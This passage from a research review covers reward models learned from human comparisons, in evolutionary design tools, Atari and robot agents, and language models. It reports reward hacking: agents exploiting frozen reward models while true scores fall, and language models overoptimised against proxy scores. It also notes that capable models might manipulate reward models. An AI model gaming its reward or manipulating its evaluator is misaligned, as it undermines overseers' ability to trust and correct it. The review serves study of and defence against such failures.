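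Brandizzi and colleagues say that the final structures were more complex than the first ones and matched the user's preferences, but they report no test in which the user rated the final structures. They were trying to show that a network could approximate a user's preferences and save time, so the experiment leaves open whether the 71 generations rated by the network produced anything the user liked more than the result of a shorter run rated by the user.

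### Micromachines and differences between users

The models in these programs learned from the person using them. Researchers working on micromachines, mechanical devices too small to see clearly without a microscope, also tried to predict the scores other users would give.

*Reduced Human Fatigue Interactive Evolutionary Computation for Micromachine Design*, by Kamalian, Zhang and colleagues, starts with automatic evolution, in which engineering calculations judge the designs, and adds a person who rates only every nth generation. In a 2005 test with 13 users, Kamalian and colleagues found that this produced significantly better resonators than the fully automatic version. The people contributed knowledge that was not in the calculations. According to Kamalian, Takagi and Agogino, people notice design flaws that engineers cannot yet simulate.

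In 2006, Kamalian and colleagues compared several ways of predicting users' scores for these designs. One was a fuzzy system, in which a design can be "fairly symmetrical" rather than just symmetrical or not. With only four rules, it predicted the user's score correctly 77% of the time on average, which the researchers equate to a 51% reduction in human effort. They also trained four types of classifier, including decision trees and a support vector machine. These were accurate in validation but did less well on the test data from users, because people scored the designs so differently. A classifier can learn one group's scoring habits in detail, while four simple rules probably capture only what most users have in common.

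In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation with Evaluation Characteristics of Multi-IEC Users*, Henmi, Iwashita and Takagi (2006) calculated the typical difference between two people's scores. Ten or eleven people scored the same 15 designs for each task. The table shows their results converted to points on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Typical difference between two people |
|---|---|
| Quality of micromachine designs | 1.1 points |
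| Lighting that suits a film heroine | 1.5 points |
| Coolness of logos | 1.8 points |
| Desirability of logos | 1.9 points |

Two people who scored at random, with all five scores equally likely, would differ by 2 points on the same measure. One person's opinion of a logo is therefore a very poor guide to another's. Henmi and colleagues wanted to use models of earlier users during the first few generations, before a program has learned the current user's taste. The program would choose the model whose predicted scores came closest to the current user's. The researchers simulated different levels of disagreement between users and concluded that the method could speed up the search for micromachines and lighting but not for logos.

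When a program has to learn one person's taste from a few choices, it helps to limit what it must learn. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, in *Adapting Models of Visual Aesthetics for Personalized Content Creation*, started with ready-made measures of visual properties such as symmetry and used a player's choices of game spaceships to adjust the weight of each. They chose this method partly because the pixel-based network of Baluja and colleagues had failed to generalise. Akase and Okada (2017), in *User evaluation prediction models based on conjoint analysis and neural networks*, predicted ratings of generated happy and sad faces better than an earlier simple network had. They combined large networks with conjoint analysis, a market research method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a preference.

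### What simulated users leave out

Henmi and colleagues used simulated users because real people's ratings fluctuate, which makes it hard to compare programs under equal conditions. A simulated user can also repeat an experiment as often as necessary. Hornby and Bongard's comparison involved 4,500 searches, many of them dozens of rounds long, which no group of volunteers would have completed. A formula gives the true score of every candidate, so the researchers know exactly how good each result is.

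But Hornby and Bongard's simulated user did not get tired, and it never missed the best drawing, even on the sixtieth grid. A model that shortens the search might help real users even more than it helped the simulated one, because plain evolution takes more rounds and would suffer more from fatigue. However, the model would also have to learn from careless choices, and the tool would pass those mistakes along its chains of comparisons.

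Simulated users also keep the same goal throughout, whereas Suga and colleagues found that people's preferences easily change during interaction. A user may start out designing a plain red dress and find after five generations that they prefer a patterned one. Hornby and Bongard's program stores every preference it has ever recorded, so the old choices would still count against the new ones. Wang and colleagues' correction could also mistake such a change for stricter marking. If the user liked all the surviving designs less than before, the program would raise every score to compensate.

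The most favourable assumption in both experiments was that the model's inputs contained enough information, in principle, to predict the score perfectly. In the test with seven functions, the network received the same numbers that the formula used to calculate the true score. Hornby and Bongard point out that their networks and their simulated user worked with different features, but the networks received the relative lengths of the lines and the angles between them, which determine how square a drawing is. When a person judges a micromachine, however, the score may depend on a manufacturing flaw that is missing from the model's inputs.

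Researchers could make simulated users more realistic without recruiting anyone. They could have Hornby and Bongard's program select the wrong drawing in 10% of rounds, and more often as the search went on. They could also change its target from a square to a triangle halfway through, or have it favour a line thickness that is not included in the networks' input. If the comparator still did better under these conditions, it would be worth running a small blind test in which people each make the same number of choices with and without the model.

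## Games and simulated robots trained from human comparisons

An Atari game keeps its own score, so researchers can check how well a program trained from human judgements actually plays. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons to train programs on seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks. The search was reinforcement learning, and the candidates were stretches of behaviour by an agent, the program that plays the game or moves the robot. The researchers also repeated the training with every comparison collected at the start, which directly tests whether a reward model needs fresh ratings during the search.

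### Acting, comparing and refitting

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning method adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts. The agent never receives the true score.
2. The program shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or says that the clips are impossible to compare, in which case the program discards the pair.
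3. The program fits the reward model to the comparisons it has collected.

The agent trains on a reward model that keeps changing, and the person sees the behaviour that the latest model has produced. For Atari, the program used only the last 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones carried enough weight. The researchers also blacked out the score on the screen, because the reward model could otherwise have learned to read it.

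Most of the raters were contractors, who took three to five seconds to judge each pair of clips. Their instructions were to play an Atari game for five minutes and then choose the clip "in which better things happen", regardless of how the agent got into that situation.

### From predicted rewards to a probability

The reward model predicts a reward for every time step, and a clip's score, R, is the sum of these predictions. The formula for pairwise comparisons from the first section then turns the scores of two clips into a probability. Christiano and colleagues write it in an equivalent form:

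P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

For example, the model might predict an average reward of 0.06 per step for one 25-step Pong clip, A, and 0.02 for another, B. The totals are then 1.5 and 0.5, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^0.5) = 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73%. If the person picks B, training lowers the predicted total for A and raises the one for B.

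Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or 71%. The correction matters more for clips whose scores are far apart, because it keeps the predicted probability of any choice from dropping below 5%. Otherwise, a lead of 10 points would make the predicted probability of the opposite choice almost zero, and one careless answer could change the model a lot.

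A comparison covers a whole clip, so the model has to infer from many comparisons which moments earned the reward. Comparing single frames would avoid this, but on the robot tasks it would have taken many more comparisons to get the same result. People also took a while to understand what was happening in very short clips.

### What the comparisons achieved

With 700 human comparisons per task, the robot agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed for the Atari agents, which received 5,500 comparisons per game. Those 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover only about 0.5% of the 50 million steps in a run. On most Atari games, human comparisons worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number from a simulated user that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Each result with human raters comes from a single run.

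The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons. The task had no score, so the evidence consists of the researchers' own comparisons and judgement of the videos.

Christiano and colleagues then used the simulated user to test the method with parts removed or changed. In one test, they replaced the comparisons with the exact true reward of each clip. This bears on whether designers should ask for choices or scores, which Hornby and Bongard's experiment with line drawings left open. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though an exact score contains more information. The researchers thought this was probably because rewards varied greatly in size, which made them hard to predict. In Atari, where they had reduced rewards to little more than plus or minus, neither kind of label was consistently better.

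Another test compared the full method's way of choosing pairs of clips with random choice. The full method used an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed the person those on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

### When all the comparisons come first

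In the most important test by Christiano and colleagues, the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the beginning of training, and the agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The researchers plot learning curves for the other games without giving scores, but they conclude that human feedback generally has to continue while the agent learns.

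This happened because of the behaviour that the clips showed, not because labels were scarce or raters were careless. The Atari version received 5,000 comparisons at the start instead of 5,500 over the whole run, and the simulated user made no mistakes. An untrained Pong agent misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and very few won ones. A model can learn from these clips that losing a point is bad, but that is only part of the game. Once the agent had stopped losing points, the model needed comparisons between a rally and a winning shot, but all the comparisons had been collected at the start.

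The test is extreme because all the early clips came from an untrained agent. It does not show how many later rounds of comparisons would have been enough.

### New agents and frozen reward models

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) studied what happens when a new agent trains on a finished reward model. The agents in its experiments, which covered nine Atari games, started with recordings of an expert player. They then trained for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each, with up to 6,800 comparisons, mostly from a simulated user. After every round, the program added about 13 new comparisons on average and refitted the reward model.

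The researchers took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any of the nine games, although starting with a reward model trained over a whole run should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and their true score fell sharply during training while the predicted reward rose. Agents whose reward model was regularly retrained had averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye.

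The reward model for Montezuma's Revenge had looked sound beforehand, because its predictions agreed well with the true score when Ibarz and colleagues tested it on play by the agent it had been trained with. A new agent starts with different behaviour and can reach situations that were missing from the play the reward model was trained on.

The timing of the predicted rewards was part of the problem. The models matched the true score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and Ibarz and colleagues say that agents can exploit rewards that come at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if a game awards points for picking up a key and the model also predicts some reward for standing next to it, an agent can collect more predicted reward by waiting beside the key than by taking it. Points are also rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so many pairs of clips are tied and give the model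 little to learn from.

Without the game score, these runs would have looked like steady progress. The score let the researchers compare predicted and true reward over millions of steps, whereas Johanson and Poli would have had to listen to tunes from every stage of an unattended run. The simulated user's labels came from the same score, so a difference in taste could not explain the gap between predicted and true reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the same combination of high predicted and low true reward when labels were noisy, when the input contained irrelevant features and when it left out part of the situation.

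Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. During normal training, the true score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, but once an agent used a loophole often enough, clips of it reached the rater and the next reward model scored it lower. This result also helps explain why NEvAr repeatedly exploited its classifier of paintings. Machado and colleagues retrained that classifier only between runs, so it was frozen during each run.

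Retraining cannot correct a fault in the ratings. In Pong and Breakout, human raters prioritised hitting the ball, so the agents sometimes dropped it to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, raters penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. The game score is a convenient standard, but people watching the game would not always reward the same things.

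### A good agent can leave behind a poor reward model

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) repeated the frozen-model test with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training made the original agent run better, but new agents trained on its frozen reward model did worse. The researchers think this is because most clips from the longer training showed good running, so the reward model had few examples of the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

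The original agent's success is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is reliable. If the goal is only a robot that runs, the agent is enough and the model can be discarded. Anyone who wants to train other agents with the model also needs ratings of bad and middling behaviour, and should test the model on a new agent first.

An ensemble helped in a much simpler world of two rooms, where the agent earned rewards for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely left it, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and a single reward model sometimes predicted very high rewards there. Some new agents followed these predictions and earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five models, the falsely high predictions became lower and every new agent did at least as well as the original. The difference appeared only in the test with new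 agents, because the original agents performed about equally well with one model or five.

### How often to ask for new comparisons

Christiano and colleagues requested human comparisons most often at the start of training. In Atari, they collected 500 comparisons of the untrained agent's behaviour, then reduced the rate roughly in proportion to 5 / (T + 5), where T is the number of steps so far in millions. The rate falls to half its initial value after 5 million steps and to a tenth after 45 million. This schedule gives the agent a usable reward model early and leaves some comparisons for behaviour that appears later.

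*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) follows a similar schedule and gives another reason for it. Longer gaps let the agent adapt to each new reward model, so the next clips are more informative. But *B-Pref* (2021), which compared methods using simulated raters, found schedules like this less effective than asking the same number of questions in every session. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), which studied language models, updated the reward model at fixed intervals and got similar results with any reasonable interval. The exact schedule probably matters less than continuing to collect human feedback.

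People cannot answer after every round. Ibarz and colleagues had their raters label clips about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) presents a method designed for such batches. It chooses a set of informative pairs together so that several people can answer at once. In the paper's tests, the method was competitive with training on the true reward.

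### Which clips to show

The results from Pong suggest showing people clips of the agent's current behaviour. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that many programs choose clips that do little to help the current agent, and that choosing clips from its recent behaviour gave substantially better results for the same number of labels. *CueLearner* (2025) describes the same need for up-to-date feedback in a method that uses a model of human feedback to refine an agent's actions. Each refinement moves the actions further from the ones people have rated, and one remedy is to collect new feedback on the refined actions.

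Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a hand-written reward formula. They train an agent on it, then ask for comparisons between that agent's behaviour and a reference agent's. When the formula ranks a pair wrongly, their training method is biased towards lowering the reward of the worse behaviour rather than raising that of the better one, which targets the errors that a search exploits. With simulated raters, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward model from scratch.

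However, the agent's current behaviour may not be the only good source of clips. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, first let the agent explore as many different situations as possible, then drew random pairs of clips from that phase. Their agents learned well in simulated benchmarks, although the clips came from before the main training. The early clips in Christiano and colleagues' test came from an agent that had not explored this way, so a lack of variety may have contributed to its failure. Variety is harder to get in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents made no progress without an expert's recordings.

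Researchers still disagree about whether a program should request comparisons of the pairs its reward model is uncertain about. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble that picked these pairs because its choices were no better than random and it slowed training. *B-Pref* found that choosing uncertain pairs gave the best results, while Adikari and colleagues report only a modest gain.

These studies do not all measure uncertainty in the same way. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses information gain, which subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual reward models from the uncertainty of their combined prediction. If two models both give clip A a 50% chance of being preferred, they are uncertain, but the person's answer will not show which model is right, so the information gain is 0 bits. If one model gives it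 95% and the other 5%, the answer will strongly favour one of them, and the gain is about 0.7 bits.

Calculating this well requires many plausible reward models, and training them one by one takes a lot of computation. Zhou and Biyik instead keep a running estimate of the uncertainty in a small number of combined weights and draw as many models from it as they need. Their method learned from comparisons at least as efficiently as the alternatives they tested, and ran much faster. But they tested it on fixed collections of recorded behaviour, which do not show how well it keeps up with a changing agent.

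Other recent methods choose pairs that are easy for a person to compare. *DAPPER* (2025) takes the two clips from different agents, because a single agent changes so gradually that its clips look alike. *SENIOR* (2025) favours pairs with clearly different motion and succeeded on six simulated and four real robot tasks. In *CLARIFY* (2025), human raters could skip unclear pairs, and they answered a larger share of the pairs that the method selected, with greater accuracy. But easy pairs are not always the most useful. In *B-Pref*, the simulated rater called more ties when the program chose uncertain pairs, yet the agents ended up with higher rewards.

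## Language models searched with reward models

Researchers can tell from an Atari game's score when an agent has started to exploit its reward model, but a summary or a piece of advice has no such score. To check whether a language model's answers are really improving, they have to ask people, which is expensive, or use a larger reward model in place of people. Both methods have shown that as a search selects harder on a reward model's scores, the answers get better at first and can later get worse.

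### Summaries judged by people

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They collected about 65,000 comparisons in which a person chose the better of two summaries of the same post, and trained a reward model to predict these choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language models to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. People preferred these summaries to those from models trained only to imitate human examples. The models trained with reinforcement learning also summarised news articles almost as well as human writers, although none of the comparisons involved news.

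The researchers then tested how strongly they could optimise the language model against the reward model. They trained several versions, allowed each to move a different distance from the starting model, and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. People preferred the lightly optimised versions' summaries to the starting model's. With more optimisation, the reward model kept predicting improvement while people's preference fell. For the most heavily optimised versions, higher scores went with summaries that people liked less.

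The same problem affected ROUGE, a formula that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. When the researchers used best-of-n selection with ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with the reward model. The reward model therefore worked better, although it also failed under heavy optimisation.

This is direct evidence of overoptimisation, because people judged the summaries that the search produced. But the curve has only a few points, and it comes from an early version of the reward model. Measuring such curves precisely for many reward models would have required an enormous number of human judgements.

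### How far a search moves a language model

To compare searches of different strength, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much a search has changed the probabilities of a language model's answers:

KL = average of ln(p_new / p_old) over the new model's answers

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities of an answer before and after the search. Suppose a model originally gives answers A and B equally often, and after training gives A 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the probabilities don't change, the divergence is 0.

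Best-of-n leaves the language model itself alone but changes which answers reach the user. An answer that outscores a fraction u of all answers becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely to come out. For n = 10, an answer at the very top becomes ten times as likely, while a median answer becomes about 50 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives a formula that depends only on n, as long as there are no ties:

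KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, the KL divergence is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. Gao and colleagues describe their results in terms of its square root, d, which here is about 2.4.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judgements by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in place of human judges. They compared pairs of answers to a wide range of written instructions and always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, held back 10,000 for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

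A language model with 1.2 billion parameters supplied the answers. The researchers used only the proxy's scores to select answers or train the language model, and recorded how the gold score changed. The gold model served as a simulated user. The experiment dates from 2022 and used only models from the GPT-3 family, which is now several generations old.

The average gold score rose and then fell, but the scores for individual questions were less regular. One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table gives the answers to it that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected.

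| Candidates (n) | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 found the usual answer to the riddle, and larger searches replaced it with worse ones. The gold model also made a mistake at the end, when it scored the pothole above the sponge, because most people would prefer the sponge.

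### The two overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula to each kind of search. R is the gain in average gold score over the original language model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α determines how fast quality improves at first, and β determines how strongly the gains shrink later. The next table shows the best-of-n formula worked out with α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration.

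| Candidates (n) | KL in nats | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates in this example. Nearly four-fifths of the gain at the peak comes from the first 16. The formula predicts that the gain disappears at twice the peak distance, which would take about 200 billion candidates here. In practice, the computation required would stop a best-of-n search long before that point.

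The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Training can reach large distances much more easily than best-of-n sampling, because each step starts from the model the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, but only with the logarithm of n, the number of samples.

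Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and also to cause the same damage. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of one method, but a limit that is safe for best-of-n may be far too strict for reinforcement learning.

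Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also fitted the results of later searches up to n = 60,000. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. They chose it because the alternatives fitted worse, and it cannot be right for very small changes because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start.

They suggest that random errors unrelated to quality lower α, while most of β comes from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

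### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies produced better answers and lost less quality to overoptimisation. With the number of comparisons fixed at 90,000, the constants α and β both changed smoothly with the proxy's size for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β fell, so a larger proxy mainly delayed and reduced the decline. Proxies needed roughly 2,000 comparisons to do better than chance, and adding more beyond that also improved results.

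Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out error withstand selection equally well when one has more parameters and the other more data. Held-out error may therefore be a fair guide when proxies of the same type learn from the same source of comparisons, though it cannot show where the peak lies.

The size of the language model made little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with. But both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. The comparison covers only two sizes, and the researchers warn that more capable models might actively manipulate a reward model, which the models they tested could not do.

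They found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one and tested it with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them up, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached at any n.

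This peak rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation between ten models trained on different amounts of data. A formula using ln M accounted for 99.0%, so the exact relationship remains uncertain. A formula proportional to M accounted for only 57%.

Either way, the returns diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%, and doubling to 600,000 would add less than 3%.

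The theory behind the formula starts from the fact that comparisons only carry information about the answers that appear in them. M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers, and only a fraction p of those are relevant to any new prompt. Even with perfect use of the data, a search cannot expect to do better than picking the best of those relevant answers. If their quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most

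σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

where K is the KL divergence that the search is allowed. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further searching cannot raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow with ln(pM). For best-of-n, K is close to ln n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would justify roughly ten times as many candidates. The value of p is unknown in practice, which means that the rule says how to change n but not where to start.

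The same formula still fitted, though a little less closely, when random mistakes made about a third of the labels differ from the gold model's preference. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so their results show the value of covering more kinds of request. Collecting more comparisons for the same requests could help less.

Neither experiment included human judges. A gold model applies one fixed standard, while people disagree, get tired and sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be good. Gao and colleagues point out that a proxy and a gold model may also share errors because both are reward models. The gold score would then not reflect those errors, and the true decline could start earlier than the curve suggests. The human judgements that Stiennon and colleagues collected support the general shape of the curve but do not confirm the formulas.

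### Ensembles remove some errors

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust an answer when they disagree. Coste and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), with an experiment modelled on Gao and colleagues'. They combined the scores cautiously, using either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

Suppose five reward models score two answers as follows.

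| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 4.0, 3.0, 1.0, 0.5, 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

A plain average selects B, while both cautious rules select A. A search using only the reward model that gave B a 4 would have badly overrated B.

In best-of-n selection, cautious ensembles of reward models almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved the final gold score by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, they always reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for KL divergence prevented it without making the results worse. The benefit remained when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. However, these results were again measured with a gold model.

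Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with similar held-out accuracy could give very different scores to the answers that a search produced. Training a language model on one reward model often failed to raise its score from another, even though both had learned from the same comparisons. Ensembles of reward models reduced this problem. They worked better when their members had been pretrained separately, on general text, than when only the final training on comparisons differed.

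Some faults remained because every reward model in the ensemble shared them. For example, language models trained to be helpful increasingly wrote their answers as lists, and all the reward models gave these answers high scores. If all five reward models add two points for a list, the lowest score is also two points too high. An ensemble can expose errors that come from chance differences in training, but not a gap or bias in the comparisons that all its members learned from.

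*From Curiosity to Caution* calls ensembles of reward models impractical because a good reward model can take as much computation to train as a language model, and organisations typically train only one for each field. Its method uses one reward model and trains a second network to predict that model's internal features on typical answers. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unfamiliar, so the method lowers the answer's score. This targets distribution shift directly, but it can also penalise an answer that is unusual because it is exceptionally good.

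Instead of running several reward models as an ensemble, developers can average their weights into a single model, so that scoring an answer takes no more compute than with one reward model. *PIRA* (2025) describes this approach as more stable on unfamiliar data and ensembles as only partly robust. It also says that many recent methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty are too complex to apply easily.

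### Penalties for leaving familiar answers

Most reinforcement learning of this kind subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score:

adjusted score = score − λ × ln(p_new / p_old)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely as in the original model loses 0.3 points. A change made in training therefore helps only if it raises the score by more than it raises the penalty. The penalty averaged over many answers equals λ times the KL divergence.

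In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked no better than ending the training sooner. It stopped the language model at a smaller KL divergence, but at any given divergence the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, while the proxy score was higher with it. The researchers caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings, and Coste and colleagues found a small penalty useful in combination with an ensemble.

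One weakness of KL divergence is that it measures the size of a change, not its quality. It can be large when a language model adopts a different but equally good style, and small when the model adopts a harmful trick. Suppose the original model gives a nonsensical answer once in a billion attempts, and the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000 points. If the trained model gives it 1% of the time, the average score rises by about ten points, but the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2.

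Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a language model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with very little KL divergence and almost no improvement in true quality. The two reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, so this failure may be rare in practice.

A strict penalty also has a drawback when the reward model is right. *PIRA* notes that such constraints often leave part of a language model's potential unused. A designer still has to choose λ, and the best value depends on how far the reward model can be trusted, which nobody knows at the start.

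### Choosing the number of candidates

In best-of-n selection, the simplest protection is a smaller n. The difficulty is deciding how small. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who distinguish four ways in which true quality can change as selection gets stronger:

- It rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls.
- It falls from the start.
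- It falls and then rises.

A single fixed limit would not suit all of these cases, because any limit wastes good candidates with the first type of reward model, while even best-of-2 is a mistake with the third. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also describes a search over prompts rather than answers. A changed prompt raised the score for matching a reference explanation from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system had learned to copy the expected wording and identified defects no more precisely than before.

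Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a procedure that looks for the selection strength at which true quality peaks. They also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random around a chosen average and closely approximates the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence. Because the average can take any value, the selection strength can change smoothly. To find the peak, HedgeTune needs true quality scores for a sample of answers. For school mathematics, a program can supply these scores by checking the results, but for advice or summaries a person has to judge the sample.

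Gui and colleagues also use a set of answers with known quality to decide when to reduce n. Their check measures how true quality changes with an answer's rank, so doubling all of a reward model's scores or squeezing them into a narrower range does not change the result. They contrast it with Best-of-Tails, which estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is and selects more cautiously when it is heavy. Best-of-Tails can work without knowing the quality of the answers, but one cannot tell from the shape of the scores alone whether the highest ones belong to excellent answers or overrated ones.

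The right n also depends on the language model that generates the candidates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) analyses this through coverage, the probability that the language model gives to good answers. If it produces an excellent answer once in 100 attempts, 10 candidates have about a 10% chance of including one, and 300 candidates have a 95% chance. But 300 candidates also have a 63% chance of including a flawed answer that occurs once in 300 attempts and that the reward model greatly overrates. A small n is likely to find a good answer without much risk of including such a flawed one if good answers are common, but if they are rare, any n large enough to find one may also make the flawed answer likely.

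Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method under a strict coverage condition, but not under more realistic ones. They also prove that it overoptimises when n is large. Their alternative calculates a cut-off from the scores of many candidates. It discards answers below the cut-off and picks one of the rest at random, with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. An answer 4 points above the cut-off is therefore twice as likely to be picked as one 2 points above, whereas best-of-n always picks the highest-scoring answer.

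The researchers prove that the quality their method guarantees does not get worse as the number of candidates grows. The guarantee is weak if the reward model's average squared error over the language model's ordinary answers is large. The method also has a setting that controls how cautious it is, and a poor choice would still lose much of the benefit.

### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers that people or reliable checks have already ranked. On most prompts in *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2025), a reward model has to score one good answer above three worse ones. Existing models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench, which used pairs of answers. Part of that drop comes from the format, because random guessing gets 25% right instead of 50%.

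Malik and colleagues report that accuracy on the new benchmark correlated strongly with the quality of best-of-n results. Accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably, since a reward model with a high benchmark score could give poor results if it was built from a different base model than the language model being trained. The correlation helps a developer choose between two reward models for best-of-n, but it does not show at what n the better one will start to select worse answers.

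A fixed benchmark also covers only a small part of what users ask. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, instead start with many unlabelled prompts and find the pairs of answers on which two reward models disagree most. At least one model must be wrong about such a pair, so each judgement of it is informative. The test revealed systematic failures on unfamiliar material. But like an ensemble, it misses mistakes that both reward models make.

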